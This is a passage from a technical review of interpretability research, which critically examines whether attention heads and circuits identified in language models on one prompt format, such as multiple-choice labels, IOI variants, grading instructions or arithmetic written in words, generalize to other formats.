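| Names of Greek letters | 0.620 | 76.7% |
| Numbers | 0.543 | 75.5% |
| Roman numerals | 0.499 | 74.3% |

The correlation between margin and accuracy was 0.934 here and 0.930 when the researchers applied the same heads to A-OKVQA, another set of image questions. But the first figure covers only five sets of labels and the second only four. On A-OKVQA, Roman numerals had a smaller margin than numbers but slightly higher accuracy. The study also doesn't show that the smaller margin causes the errors.

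Punctuation can matter even more than the choice of labels. In some models, "(A" is a single token, so the prompt contains no separate "A" for a head to attend to. In formats where this happened, average accuracy was 43.4% lower for LLaVA-1.5 and 30.6% lower for LLaVA-OV, but slightly higher for Qwen2.5-VL. A description of heads as attending to the label token can therefore stop applying when a bracket precedes the label.

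### Heads that look past the label

Tulchinskii, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2024) argue for a description that does carry over in *Listening to the Wise Few*. They studied "select-and-copy" heads in 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. For each option, they compared a head's query at the last token with its key at the line break after the option, without the adjustment for distance the model normally applies. They treated the option with the best match as the head's answer.

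The heads' answers were often more accurate than the model's own. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, four heads consistently outperformed the model on all four benchmarks. Setting the outputs of all the select-and-copy heads to zero reduced accuracy to nearly the level of random guessing.

Tulchinskii and colleagues describe these heads as invariant to the label symbols. This is plausible because the line break comes after the option's text, so a head could select an option there without using its label. The model must still convert that selection into a letter, and the Chinchilla account failed at that step, so the two findings are compatible.

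Tulchinskii and colleagues also added instructions to the prompts and compared the head they had chosen on plain prompts with one chosen for each new prompt. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, both scored 64.2% on MMLU with formal instructions. On HellaSwag, which asks for the best ending to a short text, the original head scored 58.4% and the newly chosen ones 67.9%. With instructions to adopt an emotion or play a character, the original head scored 47.8% on HellaSwag and the newly chosen ones 62.2%. The researchers conclude that the heads are stable across a wide range of prompts, which fits the MMLU results much better than the HellaSwag results.

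The format also affects where the useful information appears. A head's match with the label token was almost useless for predicting the answer without worked examples, but with five examples it predicted the answer well for some heads. The researchers suspect there are several types of select-and-copy head.

### Simplified models on unfamiliar data

The method Lieberum and colleagues used to describe the heads may explain part of the failure. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) cite the Chinchilla study as an example of the common practice of simplifying a model's activations and interpreting what remains. They tested whether simplified models still match the originals on new data.

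They trained two-layer transformers on sequences of nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket and at most 10 levels of nesting. To close a bracket correctly, the model has to find the most recent one that is still open. They then reduced the queries and keys in the second layer to their main directions, found from 1,000 training sequences.

With only four dimensions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements of brackets. On new arrangements, the original remained almost perfect, but the simplified model often made different predictions. With deeper nesting, the original was about 75% accurate. A simplified version with eight dimensions got some sequences of depth 11 and 12 wrong that the original got right.

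The main directions captured coarse features, such as whether the nesting depth was odd or even. Finer distinctions account for less of the variation in the training data, so the simplification can discard them even if the model needs them for unfamiliar sequences.

A simplification can also make a model look better than it is. When Friedman and colleagues replaced the second layer's attention with a version that attends only to the best-matching position, the simplified model did slightly better than the original on deeper nesting. Similarly, an effect called S2 Hacking lets the isolated IOI circuit outperform GPT-2 small.

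The researchers found the same problem in four-layer models trained on Java code. The simplified models matched the originals less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go, but deeper nesting in Java did not reduce the match. The gap was especially large when the models had to predict names that had appeared earlier in the code. Simplifying one head, which seems to be an induction head, reduced agreement on these predictions to 75% in Java and as low as 61% in the other languages. These are small models, and the researchers simplified only one component at a time, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a model like Chinchilla.

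Still, Lieberum and colleagues found their three dimensions using prompts labelled A to D, so those dimensions could omit something the heads need for other labels. The heads might represent list position more generally than the three dimensions suggest. The poor result with random letters is therefore stronger evidence against the three-dimensional description than against the "Nth item" hypothesis.

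### What a useful range would specify

A partial description can still be useful. The compressed version of Chinchilla's heads works on ordinary MMLU questions, and it still works when the separators and the opening sentence are changed. That may be enough to explain how the model gets from the right option to the right letter on a standard benchmark. Lieberum and colleagues argue that the best description depends on how much detail the analysis needs.

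This is a good argument against discarding the Chinchilla account because it fails on random letters, but it doesn't show that the account interprets the heads correctly. On ordinary prompts, "second item" and "the letter B" predict the same behaviour, so successful predictions there don't show which description is right. Lieberum and colleagues also wanted to understand the heads well enough to predict what they do on a wider range of prompts, where the two descriptions predict different behaviour.

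A partial description is useful for prediction only if researchers state which prompts it covers, in terms that someone can check before running the model. For multiple-choice heads, they need to specify the labels and their order, the number of options and worked examples, and whether the tokenizer keeps each label separate. "Multiple-choice questions" is too broad, and "prompts on which the heads behave as described" is circular.

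The statement should also separate claims about which heads matter, where they attend and what their queries and keys represent, because one claim can fail on a prompt where another holds. Each claim needs a measure of success and a named model, since even Llama and Qwen responded differently to shuffled letters. It also matters whether the researchers chose the range of prompts before testing or set it afterward to fit the tests that worked.

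A defensible claim about Chinchilla is that three dimensions of the queries and keys reproduce the effect of the correct letter heads' attention when the model answers questions from the study's six MMLU topics, without worked examples and with four options labelled A to D in order. The claim could extend to the other separators that Lieberum and colleagues tested, with the caveat that the description is much less accurate for random letters. It would not cover a list labelled 1, 2, C, D, or what the heads do in ordinary text.

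## Does a circuit found on one variant work on another?

We can't tell from low overlap between two circuits whether each would work on the other's prompts. Franco and colleagues found clusters of IOI prompts with different circuits but, as Makou and colleagues point out, didn't test this. Rai and colleagues tested it with 32 variants of four tasks in three models.

### How the test works

The tasks are IOI, addition, entity binding and sequence completion. In entity binding, the model reads a list such as "The key is in box D, the rose is in box C" and completes "Box D contains the". In sequence completion, it continues a repeating list of names. Each variant changes the complexity, syntax or domain of the prompts. For IOI, Rai and colleagues changed the complexity by adding a third person, the syntax by making the final clause passive or reversing the name order, and the domain by replacing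 the names with "Person X" and "Person Y". The passive and three-person prompts differ more from the original templates than Nainani and colleagues' variants do.

For each variant, they ran EAP-IG on 600 prompts and kept the top 5% of edges. They then scored the circuit on 200 new prompts from its own variant and on 200 from each variant that differed in one respect. For a circuit found on variant i and tested on variant j, the shortfall is

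shortfall(i → j) = f(Cⱼ, Dⱼ) − f(Cᵢ, Dⱼ)

where f is faithfulness, C is the circuit found on a variant and D is that variant's test prompts. Both terms use the target variant's prompts, so a transferred circuit isn't penalized when the target's own circuit also scores badly.

A small shortfall could be due to chance in the choice of test prompts. To estimate this noise, the researchers drew two random resamples of a variant's test prompts, scored the variant's own circuit on both, and recorded the difference. They repeated this 2,000 times and set the noise floor at the 95th percentile of the differences. A transfer fails if its shortfall exceeds the larger of the two variants' floors. The median floor was 0.056, and the floors ranged from 0.013 for an arithmetic variant to 0.219 for an entity-binding one.

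The floor accounts for variation in the test prompts but not in the circuit search. A second search on fresh prompts from the same variant would return a somewhat different circuit, which might also fall short of the first. Some of the failures could therefore come from the search rather than the change of variant.

### Results for 136 pairs

| Task | Pairs | Both directions work | One direction works | Neither works |
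|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 21 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 101 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Arithmetic | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 136 | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Fewer than a third of the pairs transfer in both directions, but few fail in both. Counting each direction separately, 172 of 272 transfers succeed. Three-quarters of the pairs come from entity binding in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so the totals mostly reflect that task in those two models. GPT-2 small could do only IOI and sequence completion well enough to include, and only Llama could do the arithmetic well enough.

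The rule flags any shortfall larger than the noise, however small. In arithmetic, every transferred circuit scored at least 0.90 and no more than about 0.03 below the target variant's own circuit. For practical purposes, a circuit found on "10 + 50 =" also works on "What is the addition of 20 and 40?" The sequence-completion variants changed only the length of the pattern the model had to match, so their success is little evidence that circuits transfer to reworded prompts.

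Rai and colleagues treat the seven two-way failures as their strongest evidence that variants of one task can rely on different mechanisms:

| Model | Variants A and B | On A: own circuit / B's circuit | On B: own circuit / A's circuit | Edge overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | IOI with names, letters | 0.73 / 0.60 | 0.83 / 0.56 | 0.30 |
| Llama | IOI with names, letters | 0.90 / 0.79 | 0.92 / 0.78 | 0.38 |
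| Qwen | IOI with names, letters | 0.93 / 0.66 | 0.84 / 0.76 | 0.39 |
| Llama | IOI with three people, filler sentence | 0.98 / 0.73 | 0.98 / 0.91 | 0.47 |
| Llama | First item, eighth item | 0.97 / 0.79 | 0.91 / 0.52 | 0.45 |
| Qwen | Third item, eighth item | 1.08 / 0.96 | 0.93 / 0.39 | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Fourth item, eighth item | 0.98 / 0.92 | 0.93 / 0.63 | 0.48 |

The change from names to letters is the most convincing case because the circuit for each variant fails on the other in all three models. But the change affects more than vocabulary. In "When Person X and Person Y went to the store, Person X gave a drink to Person", the word "Person" comes before every letter, including the answer. The model might use that repeated word to find the letters, which it couldn't do with ordinary names.

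The two Qwen pairs are weaker evidence. The eighth-item circuit scores 0.96 on third-item questions, which is closer to the full model than the third-item circuit's 1.08. The rule still counts this as a failure because it treats a higher score as better, even above 1. On fourth-item questions, the eighth-item circuit falls short by 0.059, barely more than the floor of 0.053.

The same feature of the rule can make a poor match count as a success. In Qwen, the circuit found on eight-item lists scores 1.98 on two-item lists, where the two-item circuit scores 1.11. Measured from the baseline, the eight-item circuit's preference for the right answer is almost twice the model's, but the transfer still counts as successful.

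### Asking about the first item or the eighth

The entity-binding variants show how a small change in a question can affect transfer. Rai and colleagues used lists of eight items and changed only which item the final sentence asked about. These are the scores of the circuit found on first-item questions and of each position's own circuit:

| Item in question | Qwen, first-item circuit | Qwen, own circuit | Llama, first-item circuit | Llama, own circuit |
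|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Second | 0.89 | 1.11 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Third | 0.78 | 1.08 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Fourth | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Fifth | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Sixth | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Seventh | 0.68 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| Eighth | 0.27 | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.91 |

On questions about the eighth item, Qwen's first-item circuit scores 0.27 and its eighth-item circuit scores 0.93. Rai and colleagues describe this in their main text as a drop from 0.93 on first-item questions, but their table gives 0.80 for those questions. They say transfer weakens as the positions get further apart. The first-item circuit does get gradually worse, but in both models the largest drop comes at the last item.

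The way models look up paired items may partly explain this. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied nine models, including the Qwen and Llama models that Rai and colleagues used, and distinguished three mechanisms. The positional mechanism finds the relevant pair's position in the list and retrieves the item there. The lexical mechanism uses the word in the question to find its partner. The reflexive mechanism uses a pointer to the answer, which the model has stored with the answer's partner.

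To separate them, the researchers patched the last token's residual stream from another prompt into the original one. The original prompt listed four people and what they love (Ann ale, Joe jam, Pete pie and Tim tea) and ended with a question about Tim. In the other prompt, Ann came second and loved pie, and the question was about Ann. After the patch, a model that relied on position would answer "jam", the second item in the original list. One that relied on the word "Ann" would answer "ale", and one that relied on a pointer to the answer would answer "pie".

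In lists of 20 pairs, position almost entirely determined the answer for the first and last pairs. For pairs in the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of Gemma-2-2b-it's behaviour, and the other two mechanisms contributed more. A formula combining all three predicted this model's output probabilities with a similarity of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. Using position alone gave 0.44, which was worse than assuming every item was equally likely.

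This explains why circuits for items at an end of the list might differ from circuits for items in the middle. The lexical mechanism requires the model to copy the box's name back to the item, which it can't do in Rai and colleagues' prompts because the item comes before its box. Middle items should therefore depend more on the reflexive mechanism. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that position remains more reliable in shorter lists, so the difference would be smaller than in the 20-pair experiment.

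It doesn't explain the largest failure, between the first and last items, since both should rely on position. The model may work out "first" and "last" from different cues, such as the start of the list and closeness to the question. The patching experiment shows that the last token carries a position, but not which edges the model used to compute it. A circuit includes those edges, so two circuits could differ even if both depend on position.

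Rewording seems to matter less here than position. Gur-Arieh and colleagues randomly chose one of 12 phrasings for each pair, such as "is stored in box" or "ended up in box", and saw the same pattern of mechanisms. Adding filler sentences between the pairs changed little at first, but by 10,000 tokens the lexical mechanism had weakened and position had become more influential, though noisier.

### Interpreting one-way transfer

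Rai and colleagues offer two explanations for the 86 pairs that transfer in only one direction. One mechanism may contain the other, or the two may be distinct but share some parts. In the second case, the shared parts would have to be enough for one variant but not for the other.

In Llama, the three-person version of IOI seems to use the same mechanism as the ordinary two-person version, plus something more. The three-person prompts end "John and Mary gave a drink to", and the answer is "Sam". The circuit found on these prompts scores 0.98 on two-person prompts, better than the two-person circuit's 0.90. The two-person circuit scores only 0.57 on three-person prompts, compared with 0.98 for the three-person circuit. A shared mechanism would make sense, because a model that can exclude two names has most of what it needs to exclude one.

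However, one-way transfer can also occur because one of the circuits is poor. In Qwen, the circuit found on lists of three items scores only 0.41 on its own variant. It fails on all six other list lengths, and the circuits found on those lengths all score higher than it does on three-item lists. This circuit accounts for six of the 86 one-way results, and we can't tell from those six whether the model handles three items differently.

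Similarly, in GPT-2 small, the circuit found on BABA prompts, in which the subject comes first, scores 0.85 on passive sentences, while the passive circuit scores 0.52. The BABA circuit also scores higher than the filler and three-person circuits on their own prompts. If each variant had a separate mechanism, we wouldn't expect a circuit from another variant to explain it better than its own circuit does. Wu and Barez found the same pattern with paraphrases of single questions and attributed it to noise in the edge scores.

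Every circuit in the comparison has 5% of the model's edges, but the circuits differ widely in faithfulness. One-way transfer would be easier to interpret if the compared circuits explained their own variants equally well. The current figure of 86 probably overstates how often variants use different mechanisms.

### Overlap is a poor guide to transfer

The median edge overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for one-way pairs and 0.45 for pairs that failed both ways. Circuits found on separate halves of the same variant overlapped by 0.58, and random circuits of this size by 0.026. Most pairs therefore overlap nearly as much as circuits from repeated searches on the same variant. Even the pairs that failed both ways share many edges. For circuits of equal size, an overlap of 0.45 means that 62% of each circuit's edges also appear in the other, compared with 73% for the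 split halves.

The split-half figure is only a rough ceiling, but circuits with similar overlap can differ in how well they transfer. In GPT-2 small, the name and letter circuits for IOI overlap by 0.30 and fail on each other's prompts. In Llama, the circuits for symbolic and worded addition overlap by 0.35, yet each works on the other's prompts almost as well as the dedicated circuit. The arithmetic result fits the view that different-looking circuits can perform the same function, while the IOI result suggests that the circuits function differently.

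Within entity binding in Qwen, overlap is more informative. It falls from 0.60–0.76 for neighbouring positions to 0.41 for the first and eighth.

### One circuit for two blended tasks

Many circuit studies pool several templates and look for one circuit. Rai and colleagues tested what this procedure finds when the prompts don't share a mechanism. They made datasets of 600 prompts, half from one task and half from another, ran EAP-IG as usual, and scored the resulting circuit on each task separately.

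In Llama, the arithmetic circuit scored 0.92 on arithmetic and −0.17 on entity binding. The entity-binding circuit scored 0.60 on entity binding and 0.12 on arithmetic. The circuit found on the blend scored 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on entity binding, at least as high as the dedicated circuit for each task. The search had combined parts of the two dedicated circuits. About 28% of the blend circuit's edges appeared in both, 15% only in the arithmetic circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither.

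The pattern held for all ten combinations of model and task pair tested with EAP-IG, and no blended circuit scored below 0.46 on either task. The blend doesn't have to be even. In GPT-2 small, when only 30% of the prompts were IOI, the circuit was 88% as faithful on IOI as a dedicated one. With EAP, a simpler method, two of nine pairs didn't show the pattern. In one of them, arithmetic and entity binding in Llama, the blended circuit scored 0.71 on arithmetic but only 0.08 on entity binding.

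The blended circuits are no larger than the dedicated ones, so a circuit with 5% of the edges must have more than one task needs. A dataset that pools 15 IOI templates could likewise produce one faithful circuit whether the model uses one mechanism or several. Checking faithfulness on each template wouldn't show which is true, since the blended circuits also score well on each task. Researchers would have to find a circuit for each template separately and test it on the others.

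This is a problem for interpreting a pooled circuit, but not necessarily for using one. Someone who only needs components that are sufficient across many wordings might prefer it. The risk is greatest for rare templates because, as Rai and colleagues note, averaging can leave a mechanism only partly recovered if few prompts use it.

### Grouping prompts before the search

Rai and colleagues propose grouping prompts before looking for circuits. Their method, DCD-Cluster, scores every edge on each prompt, keeps the highest-scoring edges that together account for 99% of the total score, and groups prompts whose remaining edges are similar. Researchers then run an ordinary circuit search on each group.

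When the dataset contained several tasks, the method put prompts from only one task in each group, although it had no access to the task labels. It also largely separated the variants in the seven pairs that failed in both directions. All the IOI prompts in those pairs, and 87–99% of the entity-binding prompts, fell into groups made up mostly of one variant. The resulting circuits clearly divided the two variants between them in four of the seven pairs, while random groups produced such a division in two of the pairs.

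Elsewhere, the groups were not consistently better than random ones, and they sometimes split prompts unnecessarily. In Llama, the method separated symbolic from worded addition exactly, even though the circuit found on each works on both. The method compares which edges score highly, so it can separate prompts that differ in wording but share a mechanism. Rai and colleagues therefore treat the groups as hypotheses, to be tested by checking whether a circuit found on one group works on another.

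They also had to specify the number of groups within a task. When the method set the number automatically, it typically made ten groups for datasets with two or three variants.

Wu and colleagues go further and suggest defining a task as the set of prompts that engage the same circuit. That would end the mismatch between human categories and the model's, but it risks making generalization true by definition. If a circuit failed on a new prompt, researchers could say that the prompt belongs to another task. The definition is useful for prediction only if researchers can assign a new prompt to a task before testing the circuit on it, and Rai and colleagues leave that problem open.

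### From symbols to sentences

Symbolic prompts are even more artificial than templates but allow tighter control. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) tested whether attention heads chosen using such prompts also affect decisions based on sentences. They gave Pythia-410M strings of 200 Bs and Cs followed by 50 As, and measured how its preference between "yes" and "no", neither of which was correct, changed with the numbers of Bs and Cs. They selected eight heads that strongly reduced this change when ablated and largely reproduced it when patched.

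In the language task, the model was given 16 reports, such as "the item is open" or "the item is not closed", and had to judge whether more of them supported one state than the other. Each state word appeared eight times whatever the right answer, so the model couldn't succeed by counting those words. It answered 77.2% of questions correctly.

Ablating the eight heads chosen on symbols lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 15.2 points for eight heads chosen on language prompts and 0.8 points for random heads from the same layers. On Li and colleagues' score combining ablation and patching, the symbolic set achieved 55.5% of the language set's advantage over random heads. The two sets shared between three and four of their eight heads on average (Jaccard overlap of 0.296).

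This is good evidence of partial transfer, but the transfer may have little to do with weighing evidence. Both tasks end in "yes" or "no", so the shared heads might just help write the answer. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their results can't separate these possibilities. The answer words did seem to matter in another of their experiments, where ablating heads chosen with the answers "various" and "successful" removed 77% of the symbolic effect when the answers were "yes" and "no", but only 38% when they were "cat" and "dog". A useful control would be to choose heads on yes/no questions that involve no counting and see whether ablating them does as much harm.

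An earlier study avoids the shared answer words. Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, found a circuit in GPT-2 Medium that completes "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are" with "C". One of its heads suppresses the repeated middle term, B, which would otherwise compete with the right answer. They then replaced the letters with words, as in "All men are humans. All humans are mortal."

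The circuit was still necessary, since ablating it lowered the model's preference for the right conclusion. But Kim and colleagues found signs that additional heads, which carry world knowledge, also influenced the answer. The letters in symbolic prompts have no real-world associations, so a search on those prompts alone would probably miss these heads.

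## Do reworded instructions and number formats use the same circuit?

Rai and colleagues mostly varied the sentences that a model had to complete. Users can also reword an instruction, ask for a different form of answer, or write "forty-four" instead of "44". These changes don't alter the problem, but they can make a model much less accurate. When that happens, the model may be using a different circuit or using the same one less effectively.

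### Rewording a grading instruction

Feldhus and colleagues traced the circuits that five language models use to rate text from 1 to 5. A typical prompt contains a sentence and the question "On a scale of 1 to 5, how grammatically acceptable is this sentence?" They paired texts that deserve opposite ratings and estimated how much each edge contributed to the difference in expected rating, which is the average of the five ratings weighted by their probabilities. The prompts in a pair differ only in the text, so the circuit shows how the text affects the rating and leaves out components that process the instruction the same way in both prompts.

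To test whether the circuits depended on wording, they traced the circuits again in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B with two new versions of each prompt. One reworded only the instruction, for example to "Rate the grammatical acceptability of this sentence on a scale from 1 to 5." The other also rephrased the question and renamed the labels in front of the text, so that "Sentence:" became "Input:", and "Premise:" and "Hypothesis:" became "Statement A:" and "Statement B:". The table gives the Jaccard overlap between the top 100 edges of each new circuit and those of the original, next to the overlap between circuits from two halves of the original data.

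| Model and task | Two halves of the data | Instruction reworded | Labels renamed too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, grammaticality | 75.6% | 67.6% | 50.0% |
| Qwen, sentence similarity | 75.2% | 59.6% | 31.6% |
| Qwen, entailment | 61.7% | 74.0% | 48.2% |
| Gemma, grammaticality | 34.9% | 56.2% | 34.1% |
| Gemma, sentence similarity | 77.2% | 59.4% | 45.6% |
| Gemma, entailment | 64.8% | 53.6% | 43.1% |

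When only the instruction is reworded, the circuits overlap by 62% on average, close to the 65% overlap between circuits found on two halves of the same data. Feldhus and colleagues therefore treat this change as small. Renaming the labels as well lowers the average to 42%, which is still far above chance but within the 24–49% range of overlap between circuits from different grading tasks.

The results vary a lot around the averages. In four of the six rows, the overlap after rewording the instruction is 8–18 points below the split-half figure. In the other two, it is above that figure, which was supposed to be the ceiling, by 21 points for Gemma on grammaticality. The comparison may also understate the effect of rewording. The two halves contain different texts, whereas the original and reworded prompts presumably contain mostly the same ones, so if wording made no difference, we would expect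 the reworded circuits to agree with the originals better than the halves agree with each other.

It's also unclear how much of the further drop comes from the labels. The original entailment question was how "logically consistent" the hypothesis is, and the new one was "To what degree does Statement B follow from Statement A?" A statement can be consistent with another without following from it, so the new question may change the task slightly.

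Components overlapped more than edges did. Their overlap was 58–83% when the instruction was reworded and 51–66% when the labels were renamed too. The models seem to use many of the same components but connect them somewhat differently. Feldhus and colleagues don't report running the original circuits on the reworded prompts, so we don't know whether the differences in edges affect the ratings.

### Ratings and yes/no answers

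Feldhus and colleagues also changed the form of the answer. In one example, Gemma-3-12B rated the similarity of two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake at 3 out of 5. When asked instead whether the sentences were similar, the model answered "No". Both answers are odd for two descriptions of the same scene, though they don't flatly contradict each other, because 3 is the middle of the scale.

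The circuits differed as well. Of the 17 attention heads analysed in Gemma-3-12B's circuits for grammaticality, three appeared in both the rating circuit and the yes/no circuit, nine only in the rating circuit, and five only in the yes/no circuit. The researchers propose that the shared components, which they call the Latent Evaluator, judge the text, and that the others convert the judgement into the requested form. On this account, inconsistent answers come mainly from the conversion.

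To test this, they recorded the shared components' activations on a prompt that called for a rating of 5 and inserted them into a yes/no prompt whose answer would normally be negative. In Qwen2.5-7B, this changed the answer to the positive label on at least 99% of pairs in four of the five tasks, and on 66% in the fifth. The effect was much weaker in the other four models, where only 3 of the 19 combinations of model and task reached 50% and 11 stayed below 10%.

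Feldhus and colleagues mostly attribute these failures to the components that convert the judgement, although they acknowledge that the shared components might hold it in a format-specific form. Another of their experiments gives some reason to take that possibility seriously. They computed the average difference between the shared components' activations on high-rated and low-rated sentences in the grammaticality task, then added it to the activations on entailment prompts. The average entailment rating rose from about 3 to between 4.2 and 5.0 in all five models. But when they took the difference from yes/no prompts about sentence similarity and added it to rating prompts for the same task, ratings barely moved in two models, fell in two and rose by 0.4 in one.

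The signal therefore carried over to a different task with the same answer format, but not to the same task with a different format. It could represent "give a high number" as easily as "this text is good". Qwen2.5-7B is the best counterexample, because activations from rating prompts made it answer "Yes" and never "5". The evidence that the other models use one format-independent judgement for both kinds of answer is weaker.

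### Instructions and worked examples

A prompt can also specify a task through examples. "The capital city of Japan is" and "England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:" should both be completed with "Tokyo" but share almost no words. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* compares these two styles on 17 simple tasks, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Accuracy can depend heavily on the prompt, and it varied by a factor of four when the task was to give a word's opposite.

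The researchers looked for attention heads whose output describes the task. They converted each head's output directly into scores for every token, as the model normally does with its final state, and compared the ten highest-scoring tokens with a list of task-describing words. For the capital-city task, head 16.25 gives high scores to tokens such as "cities" and "towns". A head counts as a lexical task head for a style of prompt if at least one of its top ten tokens is on the list for at least 10% of that style's prompts.

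On prompts the model answered correctly, instructions and examples shared an average of 73% of these heads. The heads' output depends on the task. For example, head 16.25 favours "companies" when the task is to name a product's maker. For a given task, the heads favour the same kinds of words whether the prompt uses instructions or examples.

Some of this agreement follows from the definition, because a head qualifies in either style only if it favours words from the same list. A patching experiment gives more independent evidence. The researchers averaged the heads' activations over many prompts in one style, scaled them up, and inserted them into prompts that didn't specify a task, such as "Japan:". Activations from instructions and from examples raised accuracy by similar amounts, but activations from a related task, naming a country's currency, did not. The heads accounted for 10% to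 90% of performance, depending on the task.

Prompts that led to right answers activated more of these heads, and more strongly, than prompts that led to wrong ones. Adding more examples to a prompt also increased the number and strength of active heads, and on 14 of the 17 tasks at least one of these measures rose with accuracy. Inserting scaled-up average activations from successful prompts into failed ones made the model answer some of the failed prompts correctly.

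Misleading examples can reduce the activation of the heads for the intended task. In the product-maker task, "Hwasong-6: North Korea" could illustrate either a product's maker or its country. Prompts with this example activated the heads for makers less and the heads for countries more, and the model sometimes named the country instead of the maker.

Two styles of prompt can share one part of a mechanism but rely on different attention heads for another. The paper contrasts its results with work on function vectors, another kind of task signal that attention heads produce. Davidson and colleagues found that instructions and examples rely on mostly different heads for these vectors.

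### Arithmetic in digits and in words

Language models are often much worse at adding forty-four and twenty-two than at adding 44 and 22. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (de Varda, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) examines whether circuits explain this gap. It tests 13 models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on 2,000 addition and subtraction problems written in digits, English, Spanish and Italian. Each problem had two or three numbers of two or three digits, and each prompt included one solved example in the same format.

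They defined a circuit as the 1% of MLP neurons with the most influence on the answer at the last position of the prompt. To find these neurons, they recorded the model's own answers to a problem such as "44 + 22 =" and to the same problem with its signs reversed, "44 − 22 =". They then used gradients to estimate how much each neuron contributed to the model's preference for the first answer over the second. Using the model's own answers lets researchers find the neurons it relies on even when its answer is wrong.

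| Format | Median accuracy | Average overlap with the digit circuit | Correlation between overlap and accuracy across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | – | – |
| English | 36.4% | 0.145 | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 17.9% | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Italian | 6.8% | 0.069 | 0.47 |

Models are most accurate in the formats whose circuits overlap most with the digit circuit. Within English and Spanish, models with more overlap also tend to be more accurate. The Italian correlation isn't statistically significant.

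Even for English, the overlap is modest, with about a quarter of the neurons in each circuit also appearing in the other. Random sets of this size would have an overlap of about 0.005, so the sharing is well above chance. But de Varda and colleagues don't report the overlap between circuits from two halves of the same data, so we can't tell how much of the difference between formats is noise. Estimates may be noisier in a format where the model mostly guesses, so poor performance could lower the measured overlap rather than result from it.

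Results for individual problems avoid some of this difficulty. For each problem written in words, de Varda and colleagues added up the influence of the neurons in the digit circuit, a measure they call loading. Models were more often correct on problems with higher loading. The correlation was positive and significant in 12 of 13 models in English, 11 in Spanish and 9 in Italian, with medians of 0.38, 0.32 and 0.29 respectively.

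The model almost always got a problem wrong when the problem hardly engaged the digit circuit. It was more likely to be right when the problem did engage the circuit, but it still often failed, so low engagement predicts failure better than high engagement predicts success.

But in Llama-3.1-8B, loading predicted correctness less well than entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. In English, loading accounted for 11.0% of the variation in correctness and entropy for 11.9%. The figures were 5.3% and 20.4% in Spanish, and 6.0% and 11.1% in Italian. Loading did add information that entropy lacked, and it matched or beat two probes that the researchers trained to predict correctness.

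They also checked whether the digit circuit was the only one that worked across formats. In samples where Llama-3.1-8B had solved 80% of the problems in every format, a circuit from any of the four formats predicted correctness in the other three. A digit circuit built only from problems the model had got wrong did not predict correctness in the word format. That circuit may also have been noisier, because it came from 400 problems, while the one built from correct answers came from 1,600.

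### Symbols, code and word problems

In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) studied three Llama-3 models on all four arithmetic operations, with problems written as symbols, Python code or short word problems. They conclude that failures in one format arise mostly because the model activates the same neurons differently, not because it uses a separate circuit.

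Like de Varda and colleagues, they looked at MLP neurons at the last position. In Llama-3-8B they considered only layer 16 and later, and ranked neurons first by gradients and then by actual patching. They used only problems the model had solved, and included a neuron in the shared circuit if it ranked highly in all three formats. The overlap between formats was highest among the top 50 to 100 neurons in each layer and fell as they added more, so the most important neurons were the most widely shared.

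The shared neurons matter for the answer. Naganna and colleagues set every other MLP neuron in the later layers to its average activation, leaving attention and the earlier layers intact. For addition and subtraction, faithfulness approached its maximum when they took the shared neurons from the top 100 to 500 per layer. Removing only the shared neurons quickly reduced faithfulness, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect.

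Llama-3-8B solved some problems in one format but not in another. Copying the activations of about 50 shared neurons per layer from the successful run into the failed one corrected more than 97% of failures in addition and subtraction and 80–85% in multiplication. Copying the activations of random neurons corrected almost none. Results for division were less consistent, especially when the activations came from code.

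Like Makou and colleagues' late-layer swaps between rare and common words, the patching in this experiment may simply copy the answer. Both runs contain the same numbers, so they have the same correct result. By layer 19, a simple classifier could read that result from the model's activations at the last position more than half the time, and the patched neurons include those in all later layers.

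The neurons' apparent functions support the same conclusion. Naganna and colleagues labeled neurons by what activates them, such as a range of input numbers or a pattern in the digits of the result. For addition written in symbols, about four-fifths of the labels concerned the result rather than the input numbers. Many of these neurons may therefore help the model write the answer after it has done much of the calculation.

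Judging by their labels, the shared neurons played mostly similar but not identical roles in the three formats. A neuron can have several labels, and on average only 30.6% of the shared neurons received exactly the same set in all three formats, from 20.1% in multiplication to 53.9% in addition. The sets still overlapped substantially, with an average Jaccard overlap of 0.75 between pairs of formats.

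### Calculating and spelling out

Neither of these neuron studies tests whether a circuit is specific to calculation. In *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) asked five models to calculate expressions such as "2 * 1 + 3" in digits or words. As a control, they also asked the models to spell out the expression without calculating it. The models also did several language tasks, including subject–verb agreement.

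They found edge-level circuits with EAP-IG and ran each one on the other tasks. These are the faithfulness scores on arithmetic for circuits with 2.5% of the model's edges:

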